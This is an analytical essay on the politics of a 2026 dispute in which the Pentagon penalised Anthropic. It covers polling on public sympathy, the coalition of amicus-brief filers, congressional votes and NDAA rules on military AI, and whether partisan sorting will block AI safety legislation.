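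The choice of respondents can matter nearly as much as the wording. EMI Research Solutions (2026), a market research firm, asked people from several online panels whether they supported AI firms working with the government on defence. Support was 42% in one panel and 22% in another. A difference that large between panels could explain much of the disagreement between TEAM LEWIS and ITIF.

### How many people knew about the dispute

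In ITIF's poll, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard "a lot". That leaves 44% who had heard at least something substantial. Half of those aware of the dispute called the penalty overreach, so if "aware" means that 44%, the informed sympathisers were

$$0.44 \times 0.50 = 0.22$$

or 22% of adults. The phrase "half of Americans" would more than double them. ITIF used almost that phrase in its press release, which reports the 50% as a share of Americans and leaves out the condition that they had heard of the dispute.

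Morning Consult's memo never defines "aware". If the word covers everyone who had heard anything, including "not much", the informed sympathisers could make up well over 22% of adults. If it covers only people who had heard "a lot", they made up 6%.

The memo also gives a second result, 47% for overreach and 29% for necessary, without stating whom it describes. If it describes all adults, and the aware are the 44%, then the share calling the penalty overreach among everyone else was

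$$\frac{47 - 0.44 \times 50}{0.56} \approx 45\%$$

By the same calculation, about 24% of those who had not followed the dispute thought the penalty necessary, compared with 35% of those who had. This suggests that more publicity would not necessarily help the company. The estimates also imply that more than half of Anthropic's sympathisers had heard little or nothing about the dispute until a pollster described it to them, and opinions of that kind are easy to change.

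Awareness must have risen after 25 February, since Trump's order and the designation got much more news coverage than the negotiations had. But Slingshot's interviews, which ended on 3 April, seem to be the latest published ones to ask about the dispute, and no poll on it appears to have come out since June. Nobody has measured how voters reacted to the export controls, the August ruling for Anthropic or the September ruling against it.

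### What officials stood to lose

Officials lose votes over public sympathy for a lab only if the sympathizers might otherwise support them. Democrats who sided with Anthropic in March had almost certainly already decided to vote against Trump's party. Independents in the Change Research poll favoured Anthropic by 60% to 17%, but most independents opposed the president anyway, by 60% to 35% in AIPI's June survey. The administration could mainly lose votes among its own supporters, and 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic.

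In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested how often voters punish their own side by asking a national sample to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates with different parties and policies. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings, prosecuting journalists or closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party. They estimated that only about 3.5% of voters would realistically abandon their preferred candidate over such a position, and strong partisans were the least likely to do so.

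Experiments with hypothetical candidates can't establish how people vote in real elections, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real one. On the eve of a 2017 special election in Montana, Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate for Congress, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by mail, so Graham and Svolik compared their votes with those cast on election day to see how much support he lost because of the assault. The effect was smaller in more partisan precincts, and Gianforte won.

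Their estimate allows a rough calculation for a lab. Everyone in the experiment read about the candidate's position, whereas perhaps 44% of adults knew of the Anthropic dispute. If the same 3.5% of a Republican candidate's voters would desert over it, and only those who had heard of it could, the candidate loses

$$0.44 \times 3.5\% \approx 1.5\%$$

of his voters. In an evenly divided district, where he expects 50% of the vote, that is about 0.8 points. If all the deserters vote for his opponent, the margin moves by about 1.5 points, enough to decide a very close race. The true figure is probably smaller. Punishing a company looks less serious than ignoring a court, and 44% of the Republicans who knew about the dispute thought the penalty was necessary. The men responsible weren't on the ballot either, since Hegseth holds an appointed office and the Constitution bars Trump from another term.

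Most Americans object to this kind of pressure when objecting doesn't require them to give anything up. YouGov's *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026) reports a February survey of 2,255 adult citizens in which 70% thought it unacceptable for a president to threaten the broadcast licences of television stations that often criticise him, and 72% objected to threats to withhold federal funds for political leverage. The questions named no president and didn't ask people to weigh the threats against a party's policies, so respondents could condemn them without voting for the other side.

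Most voters also gave the subject little thought. In March, an Economist/YouGov poll asked people which of 15 issues mattered most to them. AI was not on the list, and 5% chose civil liberties. In the same poll, 29% viewed Hegseth favourably and 43% unfavourably, and 40% wanted Trump to fire him. But he was running a war that most of the public thought Trump should have taken to Congress first, so the Anthropic dispute probably had little to do with his ratings.

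Sympathisers can also help a company by buying from it, without changing their vote. However, Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue, and replacing each billion would take more than four million new subscribers paying about $20 a month for a year. The downloads of early March were helpful publicity, but most people who try a free chatbot never pay for one.

### Florida's fight with Disney

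The closest precedent is Florida's quarrel with Disney. In 2022 Disney's chief executive criticised a state law that restricted classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Governor Ron DeSantis and the Republican legislature responded with a law abolishing the special district through which Disney governed the land around its theme parks. They later kept the district but put it under a board that DeSantis appointed.

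In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in the spring of 2023, about three in four Americans, including more than six in ten Republicans, said they were less likely to support a candidate who favoured laws to punish companies for their political or cultural stances. Yet more Republicans thought better of DeSantis because of his fight with Disney than thought worse of him. The general question about punishing companies resembles ITIF's question about companies' responsibilities, and the question about DeSantis resembles Change Research's question about Hegseth.

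DeSantis had also won re-election by 19 points, about seven months after he moved against the district. Florida was becoming more Republican and his opponent was weak, so the fight may have lost him some votes, but not nearly enough to threaten his re-election. He took on Disney even though it is one of the best-known companies in the world and employs tens of thousands of people in Florida.

Anthropic is much less famous than Disney, but it had a more popular cause. Disney had opposed a law that most Republican voters liked, while Anthropic refused, among other things, to help with mass surveillance of Americans, which more Republicans in ITIF's poll called too dangerous than called necessary. But in 2023 DeSantis was competing for the Republican presidential nomination, and his rivals, including Trump, mocked him over the feud, so Republican voters who disliked the punishment of Disney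 could agree with another leader of their own party. In 2026 the party's leader was the one punishing Anthropic.

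## Who defended Anthropic, and what it achieved

A few well-organised groups can protect a company even if voters do nothing for it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). To follow his reasoning, suppose that a government penalty on an AI lab costs Microsoft, which builds the lab's models into its own products, $50 million. The penalty also costs ten million ordinary users $20 each, or $200 million in total. A legal brief against the penalty would cost $200,000 and raise the chance of overturning it by one percentage point. The expected gains from the brief are

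$$0.01 \times \$50{,}000{,}000 = \$500{,}000 \text{ for Microsoft} \qquad 0.01 \times \$20 = \$0.20 \text{ for each user}$$

Microsoft pays for the brief because it expects to gain more than the brief costs. No single user expects to gain enough to pay for it alone. If all ten million users paid two cents each, each could expect 20 cents back, but each does better still by letting the others pay. So the users may do nothing, even though together they lose four times as much as Microsoft.

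The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that when a policy's costs fall on a few people and its benefits are spread thinly over many, the few fight hard and the many hardly notice. A penalty on a lab fits this pattern, because the lab and its business partners bear the costs while any gain in military safety goes to the whole country.

The pessimistic argument about defenders still holds only if organised interests would not defend a lab either. They might not, because companies that sell to the government may fear being punished next, and rival labs may pick up the contracts that the punished lab loses. The Anthropic case is a good test because many interested parties explained their reasons in amicus briefs, which are legal arguments that outsiders submit to a court.

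### Companies with contracts at stake

Microsoft filed its brief on 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued. Microsoft (2026) openly acknowledged its own interest, since it builds Anthropic's models into products that it sells to the Pentagon. Under the designation, the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, but contractors had to comply at once. Microsoft would have had to find every affected product, rebuild it and show that the new version still met the contract.

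Microsoft asked the judge only for a temporary pause for existing contracts so that the two sides could negotiate. This would have protected Microsoft's sales but would not have helped Anthropic win new contracts. Microsoft also endorsed limits on AI, though narrower ones than Anthropic's. It opposed domestic mass surveillance and letting machines "independently start a war". Unlike Anthropic's rule, Microsoft's would allow a weapon to pick its own targets in a war that people started.

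Microsoft, a large military supplier, criticised the Pentagon in public although it had a good deal to lose. Its name does not appear in the list of briefs that opens the D.C. Circuit's opinion, so it seems to have taken that risk only in the California case.

Trade associations reduce the risk of defending Anthropic by spreading it among their members. In early March the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google, Nvidia and Amazon, wrote that emergency powers "exist for genuine emergencies" and that the parties should settle contract disputes through negotiation, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*. CCIA, whose members include Meta, asked the Pentagon to "refine" its approach. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that groups representing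 Google and Apple also appealed to Trump himself.

After the letters failed, the associations filed together as Industry Trade Associations (2026), submitting a brief in California in March. They then filed in the D.C. Circuit and returned to the California court in June. The D.C. Circuit filing, *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), concentrated on the risks that the designation created for federal buying in general. The associations' members want to know that losing an argument over a contract will not lose them the rest of their business, and they would want that just as much if the punished supplier were careless about safety.

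ACT, a smaller association, filed on behalf of software developers. It spoke for small businesses, which it thought could not tell what the ban covered, though Apple reportedly provides most of its funding. Apple's interests, like Google's and Amazon's, were represented in the courts only by associations.

No rival lab filed in its own name at the appeals court, which is roughly what Olson's reasoning predicts. OpenAI and Google would each benefit if the courts limited the government's power to blacklist suppliers, even if it didn't pay for a brief, and each could win some of Anthropic's lost business in the meantime.

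### Defenders with nothing to sell

Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in the California case in a personal capacity, according to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026). They argued that the Pentagon had acted "recklessly" when it could have cancelled the contract and found another supplier. They also defended Anthropic's limits, writing that the best current systems cannot safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. They were criticising a customer that their own employers wanted to keep. But they are a tiny fraction of the two workforces, and the filing does not commit either company to anything.

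Nearly two dozen retired senior officers and former service secretaries objected that civilian leaders had used national-security powers for "retribution against a private company", and warned that technology firms would become reluctant to work with the military. Their support helps rebut the government's claim of military need, since they had spent their careers depending on military suppliers. Their objection did not depend on agreeing with Anthropic about autonomous weapons.

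The free-speech groups took the strongest legal position. They were the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends speakers of all political views, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the libertarian Cato Institute. They argued that Anthropic's choices about what Claude will produce are expression, so forcing the company to change them is compelled speech.

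People who want AI safety law should be wary of this argument even if they want Anthropic to win. If courts treat a model's output as its maker's speech, a statute that forbids models to produce certain things also restricts speech, and a lab can use the precedent to challenge it.

The American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal workers' union, described the designation in its brief as the latest step in a campaign to use "national security" against unions, law firms and universities. Many trade unionists fear what AI will do to jobs, so the brief counts against the idea that the administration's opponents would abandon an AI company. But the union was mainly defending itself, and it would have had much less to say if a friendlier president had imposed the penalty.

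A group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists filed the brief that came closest to defending Anthropic's decision itself. They described the company's limits as "caution, not defiance" and noted that the Vatican had spoken against autonomous weapons since at least 2013. Theirs was the only brief whose support depended almost entirely on what the limits were.

By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, it had received 15 briefs supporting Anthropic. Several came from the political right, including one from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, and one from the Freedom Economy Business Association. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a free-market group, argued that the government had violated the First Amendment, according to its law firm, BCLP (2026). In another brief, 149 former judges argued that national security creates no exception to ordinary judicial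 review, according to Gibson Dunn (2026). Conservative organisations were therefore much more divided over the dispute than Republican voters, most of whom sided with Hegseth in the Change Research poll.

### Groups that backed neither side, and the one that backed the Pentagon

Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights, the Abolitionist Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project told the California court that they supported neither party. They argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude was already illegal because it left people too little time to judge whether a target was lawful. They accused the Pentagon and Anthropic of "already jointly committing war crimes", including in the war with Iran.

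The pessimistic argument is about these people, who oppose the administration but think too badly of the company to help it. Their complaint is also hard for Anthropic to answer, because its limits left the Pentagon free to use Claude in choosing targets as long as people stayed in charge. But they were a minority on their side of politics. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil-liberties group, both filed in support of Anthropic.

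Only one of the briefs at the appeals court, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the Pentagon. Wilson's reasoning helps to explain why no others did. If the designation made the military safer, every American gained slightly, but nobody gained enough to hire a lawyer. The Justice Department was also already arguing the case, so the government's sympathisers had less need to file.

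The fifteen-to-one split in briefs is good evidence of which interests cared about the case, but the panel ruled against the side with fifteen, so the split is poor evidence of influence.

### The company, its limits and the rule of law

A person can defend Anthropic itself, the limits it set, or the principle that officials must follow the law when they punish anyone. Someone can hold one of these positions without holding the others, so the position each person holds determines whether they would join the defense in the next dispute.

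| Defender | What it mainly defended | Would the same reason cover a lab punished over something else? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its own products and contracts | Yes, if Microsoft used that lab's models |
| Trade associations | Predictable government buying | Yes, for any supplier |
| FIRE, EFF and Cato | Free speech | Yes, if officials were punishing speech |
| Retired officers | Lawful use of security powers | Yes, if officials stretched those powers |
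| Federal employees' union | Resistance to this administration's reprisals | Probably, under this administration |
| Google and OpenAI employees | The limits, and open debate among AI researchers | In part |
| Catholic ethicists | The limits | No |

Nobody in the table was mainly defending Anthropic as a company. This helps a lab in an unpopular industry, because dislike of the industry does little to weaken an argument about free speech or contract law.

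It also means the defenders might have been content with an outcome that was bad for Anthropic. A group that objects to the government stretching its powers has no complaint if the government follows every procedure and never buys from the company again. Even Representative Sam Liccardo, the Democrat who did most for Anthropic in the House, conceded that the Pentagon "certainly has a right" to choose another supplier.

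### Letters, statements and a party-line vote

On 5 March, 35 former officials, advocates and executives wrote to the leaders of the two Armed Services committees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the letter. Its signatories included former CIA director Michael Hayden, former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, and the chief executive of Inflection AI, a small AI company. The signatories asked Congress to pass laws governing AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, to investigate the treatment of Anthropic, and to reserve supply-chain-risk designations for foreign threats.

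Few of the signatories who had worked for Republicans still held a position the president could threaten, and Republicans in office were more careful. Senator Thom Tillis, an Armed Services Committee member who was not running for re-election, called the public quarrel "sophomoric" the day before the Pentagon's deadline and wanted Congress to have a say on mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*. The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, expected a settlement and said that if Anthropic refused, "there are other sources".

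After the designation, Republicans whom NOTUS interviewed neither endorsed nor criticised Hegseth. Representative Brian Mast wanted American AI companies, including Anthropic, "in our toolbox" for the race with China. Senator Mike Rounds said he was waiting for a briefing. Their reluctance deprived Hegseth of allies, but he could keep the designation in force without anyone's approval.

Democrats objected openly, which was much easier for them. In *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), Sen. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on defence spending, defended both the limits and free enterprise. He accused the administration of borrowing from "Xi Jinping's playbook" and predicted that the courts would probably throw out the designation.

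On 4 March, the House Financial Services Committee was renewing the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic. Liccardo, whose district is in Silicon Valley, forced a vote on an amendment that would have forbidden agencies to blacklist a company for refusing to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. The committee rejected the amendment by 16 votes to 25, and Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports that members divided by party.

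The vote was less close than it looks. Five switched votes would have produced a 21–20 majority, but none of the 25 Republicans supported the amendment. If they had split like Republican voters in the Change Research poll, where 14% sided with Anthropic, three or four would have supported it and it would still have failed. If they had split like the Republicans in ITIF's poll who knew about the dispute, 39% of whom called the penalty overreach, nine or ten would have supported it and it would have passed. On either measure, Republican legislators were more united than Republican voters.

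Rep. Sam Liccardo appealed to public opinion, citing Gallup's finding that most Republicans put safety rules ahead of speed, according to his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026). That support changed no votes on a question about one company and one president.

Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, thought the amendment "out of place" in a law that usually has support from both parties. The Republican chairman, French Hill, thought the act should deal with scarcity and worried about undercutting the government's authority. He added that the government will always buy things for uses some supplier dislikes, and that this does not make its decisions punitive. His argument is sound for an ordinary purchase, but not for an order to every federal agency.

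Party discipline is probably the larger part of the explanation. The same committee approved a measure against conflicts of interest in investments under the same act, with votes from both parties, so its Republicans were willing to restrain the executive in some ways. But a similar measure failed 14–13 on party lines in the Senate Armed Services Committee in June, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Block Pentagon Investment Ban Aimed at Trump Family*. Rounds thought Trump would have considered it "a cheap shot". Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin said Republican colleagues repeatedly told the committee they did not want to offend the president. She is a partisan witness, but Rounds's explanation supports her account.

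The June export controls drew a bipartisan response. Six days after they began, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to the commerce secretary, asking for the legal basis, the technical evaluations and the criteria behind the decision (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

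Several things made it easier for Republicans to sign this letter than to vote for Liccardo's amendment. They could question the controls without calling them wrong. Nobody at the White House had insulted Anthropic that week, so questioning the controls was not an obvious attack on the president. The controls also concerned a product on general sale, and Republicans who want American labs to win could see that the same power might be used to stop any of those labs. According to CyberScoop, many cybersecurity professionals had dismissed the security concern as ill-founded, and this gave sceptics in Congress a technical reason as well.

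In August, five senators wrote to the administration about its limits on access to advanced models, and the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) names only Democrats among them. The cooperation in the June letter does not appear to have become a lasting alliance.

### The defence bill for 2027

Legislators who wanted to do more than write letters looked to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence-policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In March, Senator Adam Schiff was drafting limits on military AI and considering adding them to that bill, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Government Executive's *Senator eyes updating NDAA with AI use guidance* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly was discussing a framework for military AI with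 colleagues.

Several of these ideas reached the Senate version, which the Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the text to a bill that Coons and Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority included it in the basic draft. Republicans who would not criticise the penalty on Anthropic still accepted the Democrats' rules on military AI, probably because the rules named no company and blamed nobody.

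The Senate text would require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down. It would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of how its systems select targets and a register of failures and near misses.

These rules overlap only partly with Anthropic's limits. Coons had described the company as refusing autonomous operations "without a human-enabled off switch", and the Senate text does require something like an off switch. But Anthropic's terms excluded weapons that attack without a person approving each strike, while the Senate text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon's own directive already uses without clearly defining it. A weapon could therefore meet the Senate's standard and still violate Anthropic's terms. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize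 uses" of the technology.

The bill would forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang finds its protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. This matters because Amodei's objection was that existing law had gaps that AI would make easier to exploit.

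The House version gives the Pentagon more freedom. It tells the department to update its directive and consider many of the same subjects, but it is less detailed. On the House floor, members adopted by voice vote an amendment from André Carson, a Democrat, that would make the Pentagon publish unclassified summaries of its reports on the policy, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*.

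Neither version of the FY2027 NDAA seems to include the rule the 35 signatories wanted most for companies, which would reserve supply-chain-risk designations for foreign threats. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), which reviewed both bills by subject in July, lists no such rule. One House provision would let the Pentagon ban certain AI platforms and remove them from its systems. It may be aimed at Chinese models, but if it also covers American ones, future officials would have another way to do what Hegseth did to Anthropic.

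Field's list includes protections for other suppliers. One House provision would stop the defence secretary from disrupting payments to contractors without evidence or a breach of the law. Another provision in the package would limit his power to change missile makers' contracts or intervene in their internal affairs. So members of both parties were willing to protect traditional arms suppliers from the Pentagon. Those companies have lobbied the armed services committees for decades and employ people in many districts. AI labs also have money, but they are new to this kind of lobbying, and a rule about blacklisting would have reminded people of Anthropic.

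The Senate version also includes a provision from Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, that would make the Pentagon buy AI competitively and favour arrangements with several suppliers, according to the *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* from Warren's office. This could help or hurt a lab like Anthropic. With several suppliers, the Pentagon would have less reason to panic when one refuses a use, and so less excuse to punish it. But it could also replace that supplier more easily, which would weaken the lab's negotiating position.

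None of this was law by the autumn. Cooper and Burke noted in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), that the House had passed its bill and the Senate committee had approved another. Negotiators still had to reconcile the two. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opened the list of objections in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) with limits on share buybacks and the government's claims on contractors' technical data. It was focused on issues that threatened many more of its members than a fight over AI contracts did.

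If the negotiators drop the Senate's AI rules, the administration will decide alone. In June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

### What the coalition obtained

The defenders did not get the penalty lifted. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington, and the exclusion under the 2018 law still stands. The briefs may have helped in California. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein had argued there that Congress wrote the older designation law to address hidden sabotage by adversaries, and Judge Lin later held that Anthropic did not fit that law's definition. But Anthropic's own lawyers also challenged the designation, and judges seldom say which filing persuaded them.

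Anthropic's defenders may have helped to narrow Hegseth's ban on all business with the company to a formal designation that covered only defence work. The trade associations were protesting in early March when Amodei said, according to NOTUS, that the Pentagon had committed to the "least restrictive" measures. But no statute allowed the broader ban, which is enough to explain the narrowing without the lobbying.

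In Congress, the coalition made more progress on its policy ideas than on helping Anthropic. Republicans helped draft a bill that includes rules on military AI, and legislators in both parties have questioned in writing the precedent set by Anthropic's treatment. But Congress has not limited the power that the Pentagon used against the company.

The support also lasted. On 20 October, eight months after the dispute became public, the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, former security officials and the Catholic theologians urged the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. A president who considers punishing another large lab can expect a long and embarrassing lawsuit. That probably would not deter him, since the same prospect did not stop the Commerce Department from imposing export controls on Anthropic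 in June, while the first lawsuits were still running.

Microsoft took a commercial risk to defend Anthropic, and the employees took a personal one, so it is not generally true that no organised group would take risks to defend a lab. But the people with the power to end the penalty quickly were Republicans in Congress and the administration, and hardly any of them would accept political damage to do it.

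### A smaller lab, or a lab punished by Democrats

Anthropic was an unusually easy lab to defend. Liccardo described it as a $380 billion company, other firms used its models in their products, and it had been punished over two limits that most of the public supports.

A smaller lab would lack the defenders who had money at stake. If Microsoft had not built Claude into its products, the designation would have cost it nothing, and Olson's calculation would have come out differently. The trade associations would still dislike the precedent, but they would have less reason to risk their standing with the administration for a firm that few of their members deal with. FIRE and the ACLU would probably still defend the lab, because such groups routinely represent people with no money or allies.

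Free lawyers do not replace lost customers, however. Suppose a lab has nine months of cash and a designation drives away customers who provide half its revenue. Anthropic waited almost six months for a final ruling from the first court, and the appeals were still unsettled more than a month after the second court ruled. A small lab in that position could go out of business before winning its case, or accept the government's terms in the first month. Officials who understand this can get what they want from small labs by threatening them, and the public may never hear about it.

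Support for Anthropic also depended on why the government punished it. If the government had punished Anthropic for refusing to share its models' inner workings with inspectors, or for opposing a bill, the Catholic ethicists would have had no reason to file, and some of the Google and OpenAI employees might have disagreed with the company.

If a Democratic president punished a conservative lab, much of the coalition would probably form again. The trade associations object to unpredictable government buying, whichever party is in power. FIRE and Cato criticise both parties, and the ACLU has already represented the NRA against a Democratic official. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and the Freedom Economy Business Association would, if anything, be more eager to join. The federal employees' union would be the most likely to stay out, because its brief was about Trump's conduct toward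 his opponents. The America First Policy Institute might well change sides.

In Congress the parties would presumably switch roles. Republicans would propose an amendment against blacklisting, and the Democrats who supported Liccardo would have to decide whether to vote against their own president. Some would have spent years calling for stricter control of AI companies, which would give them a defensible reason to vote no.

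## How partisan sorting affects AI safety law

Legislators who would not defend Anthropic could still write limits like its own into law, and officials would find it harder to punish a lab for obeying a statute. According to one argument, partisan sorting will prevent such laws. Voters' opinions of AI increasingly match their party, and legislators vote as their party's voters want because those voters choose them in primaries. Most federal laws need votes from both parties, so if only one party's voters want AI safety rules, Congress will not pass any.

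A partisan gap alone does not lead to that conclusion. Suppose the parties are equal in size, *s*% of their voters combined support a rule, and Democrats are *g* points more supportive than Republicans. Republican support is then

$$s - \frac{g}{2}$$

and most Republicans still support the rule unless *g* exceeds 2(*s* − 50). If overall support is 70%, the gap would have to pass 40 points before a Republican legislator who followed his voters had reason to vote no. At 55%, a gap of 10 points would be enough. The widest gaps on AI's risks and regulation in 2026 were around 24 points, so sorting threatens rules that have narrow support much more than rules that have broad support. It could also block a popular rule if legislators listen to someone other than the majority of their voters.

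### Support for particular rules

Most rules that Congress has considered have broad support. AIPI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, asked likely voters about several of them in its June 2026 survey.

| Rule | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies test the most powerful models for safety before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Protect AI employees who report dangers (AI Whistleblower Protection Act) | 68% | 70% | 2 |
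| Guarantee an "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Mandatory safety measures rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Compulsory rather than voluntary government review before release | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, rather than mostly company testing | 76% | 64% | 12 |

With about 350 voters from each party, chance could produce a gap of up to about 10 points, so only the last gap is clearly real. The off-switch question included no argument against the idea, which inflates agreement. The whistleblower question described the bill as bipartisan and named a sponsor from each party, Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons, which gave partisans on both sides a cue to say yes. The question on safety tests is better evidence because it named no politician and included an argument on each side, and support was still identical.

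In a September Politico poll of over 2,000 adults, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans said they would stop developing AI if they saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, concludes from this that an anti-AI candidate would easily beat a pro-AI one. But the poll asked people to imagine themselves as developers facing the end of the world, and 38% still said they would continue. The answers are weak evidence of how people would vote in an election or on an audit requirement.

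The best evidence that support for AI rules need not follow politics comes from outside the American party system. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, asking how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. Average support was above the midpoint in every country and among the highest in the United States. Neither people's self-placement between left and right nor their trust in government predicted their answer. People who thought AI risky were more supportive, as were those who knew more about it.

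Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options with varying features so that researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice. The options were proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. People chose safety-first proposals 12 points more often than innovation-first ones, about four times the effect of either other feature. If the survey assigned features independently and evenly, half of the pairs would have had the same objective, and people would have chosen safety over innovation about 62% of the time in the other half. Left-right ideology made no difference here either.

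These survey results do not prove that American opinion on AI rules is nonpartisan. Only 2,012 of the respondents were American, so averaging across seven countries could hide an American divide. Left-right ideology is also not the same as party, and a Republican populist may call himself conservative and still want AI companies controlled. The proposals carried no party labels, unlike real bills. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, a group that includes most legislators and large donors, favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

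Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, found that politics did matter in Germany. They analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, using a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others. Support for legal requirements for AI depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. Cremaschi and colleagues measured alignment by voting intention, while Lundgren and Tallberg used ideology. Party may shape these opinions where general ideology does not, as one would expect if voters take cues from party leaders. The results may also differ because the German interviews are older, or because a yes-or-no question about legal requirements divides people whom a seven-point scale puts close together.

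### Why loosening rules can raise demand for them

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien gave a reason to expect public demand for AI rules to grow under Trump. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), he argued that voters respond to policy much as a thermostat responds to temperature. A thermostat calls for more heat when the room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. In the same way, voters want more of a policy when they have less of it than they would like:

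$$R = P^* - P$$

Here *R* is how much more policy people want, *P\** is their ideal amount, and *P* is the current amount. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on public spending. For example, after defence spending rose, fewer people wanted further increases.

If voters want regulation of strength 6 out of 10 and have 4, loosening it to 3 raises their demand for more regulation from 2 points to 3, even though their ideal hasn't changed. In a recent example, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Gallup, after Trump severely tightened enforcement. Among Republicans it fell from 88% to 48%, so voters can react against a policy that goes too far even when their own party is responsible.

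The theory predicts that voters in both parties will move in the same direction, while sorting predicts that they will move apart. Trump revoked President Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office and then opposed state rules, so *P*, the amount of regulation in place, fell. In early 2026, 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, even though their own party was in charge. That fits the theory, but incidents with rogue AI agents could also have raised *P\**, the amount of regulation people want. Separating the two effects would require a poll question asked in the same words since 2024, with results reported by party.

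In his thermostatic model of public opinion, Wlezien expected voters to respond strongly to policy only on subjects they follow, and few voters follow AI policy. Republicans who trust Trump may also assume that he is handling the issue. If voters do respond, their demand for regulation falls once the government acts, which is a drawback for people who want strict rules. A modest transparency law might satisfy voters who do not know what it leaves out, and the pressure for a stronger one would fade.

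### The fight over state laws

Legislators' behaviour is easiest to see in the fight over preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies want it because they would rather follow one law than fifty. Many safety advocates oppose it because only states have passed binding safety rules.

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could have passed the ban without Democratic votes, but opposition within their own party stopped them. Seventeen Republican governors wrote in protest, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated with Ted Cruz. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

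The 99 votes to remove the ban overstate opposition to it, because Cruz had championed the ban and voted to remove it once he knew he would lose. Removing it still required real Republican opposition, since the 47 Democrats could not have done so alone. Those Republicans' position was also close to that of their voters. In AIPI's survey a year later, 20% of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI, and 67% would let states regulate it, either indefinitely or until Congress passes a law.

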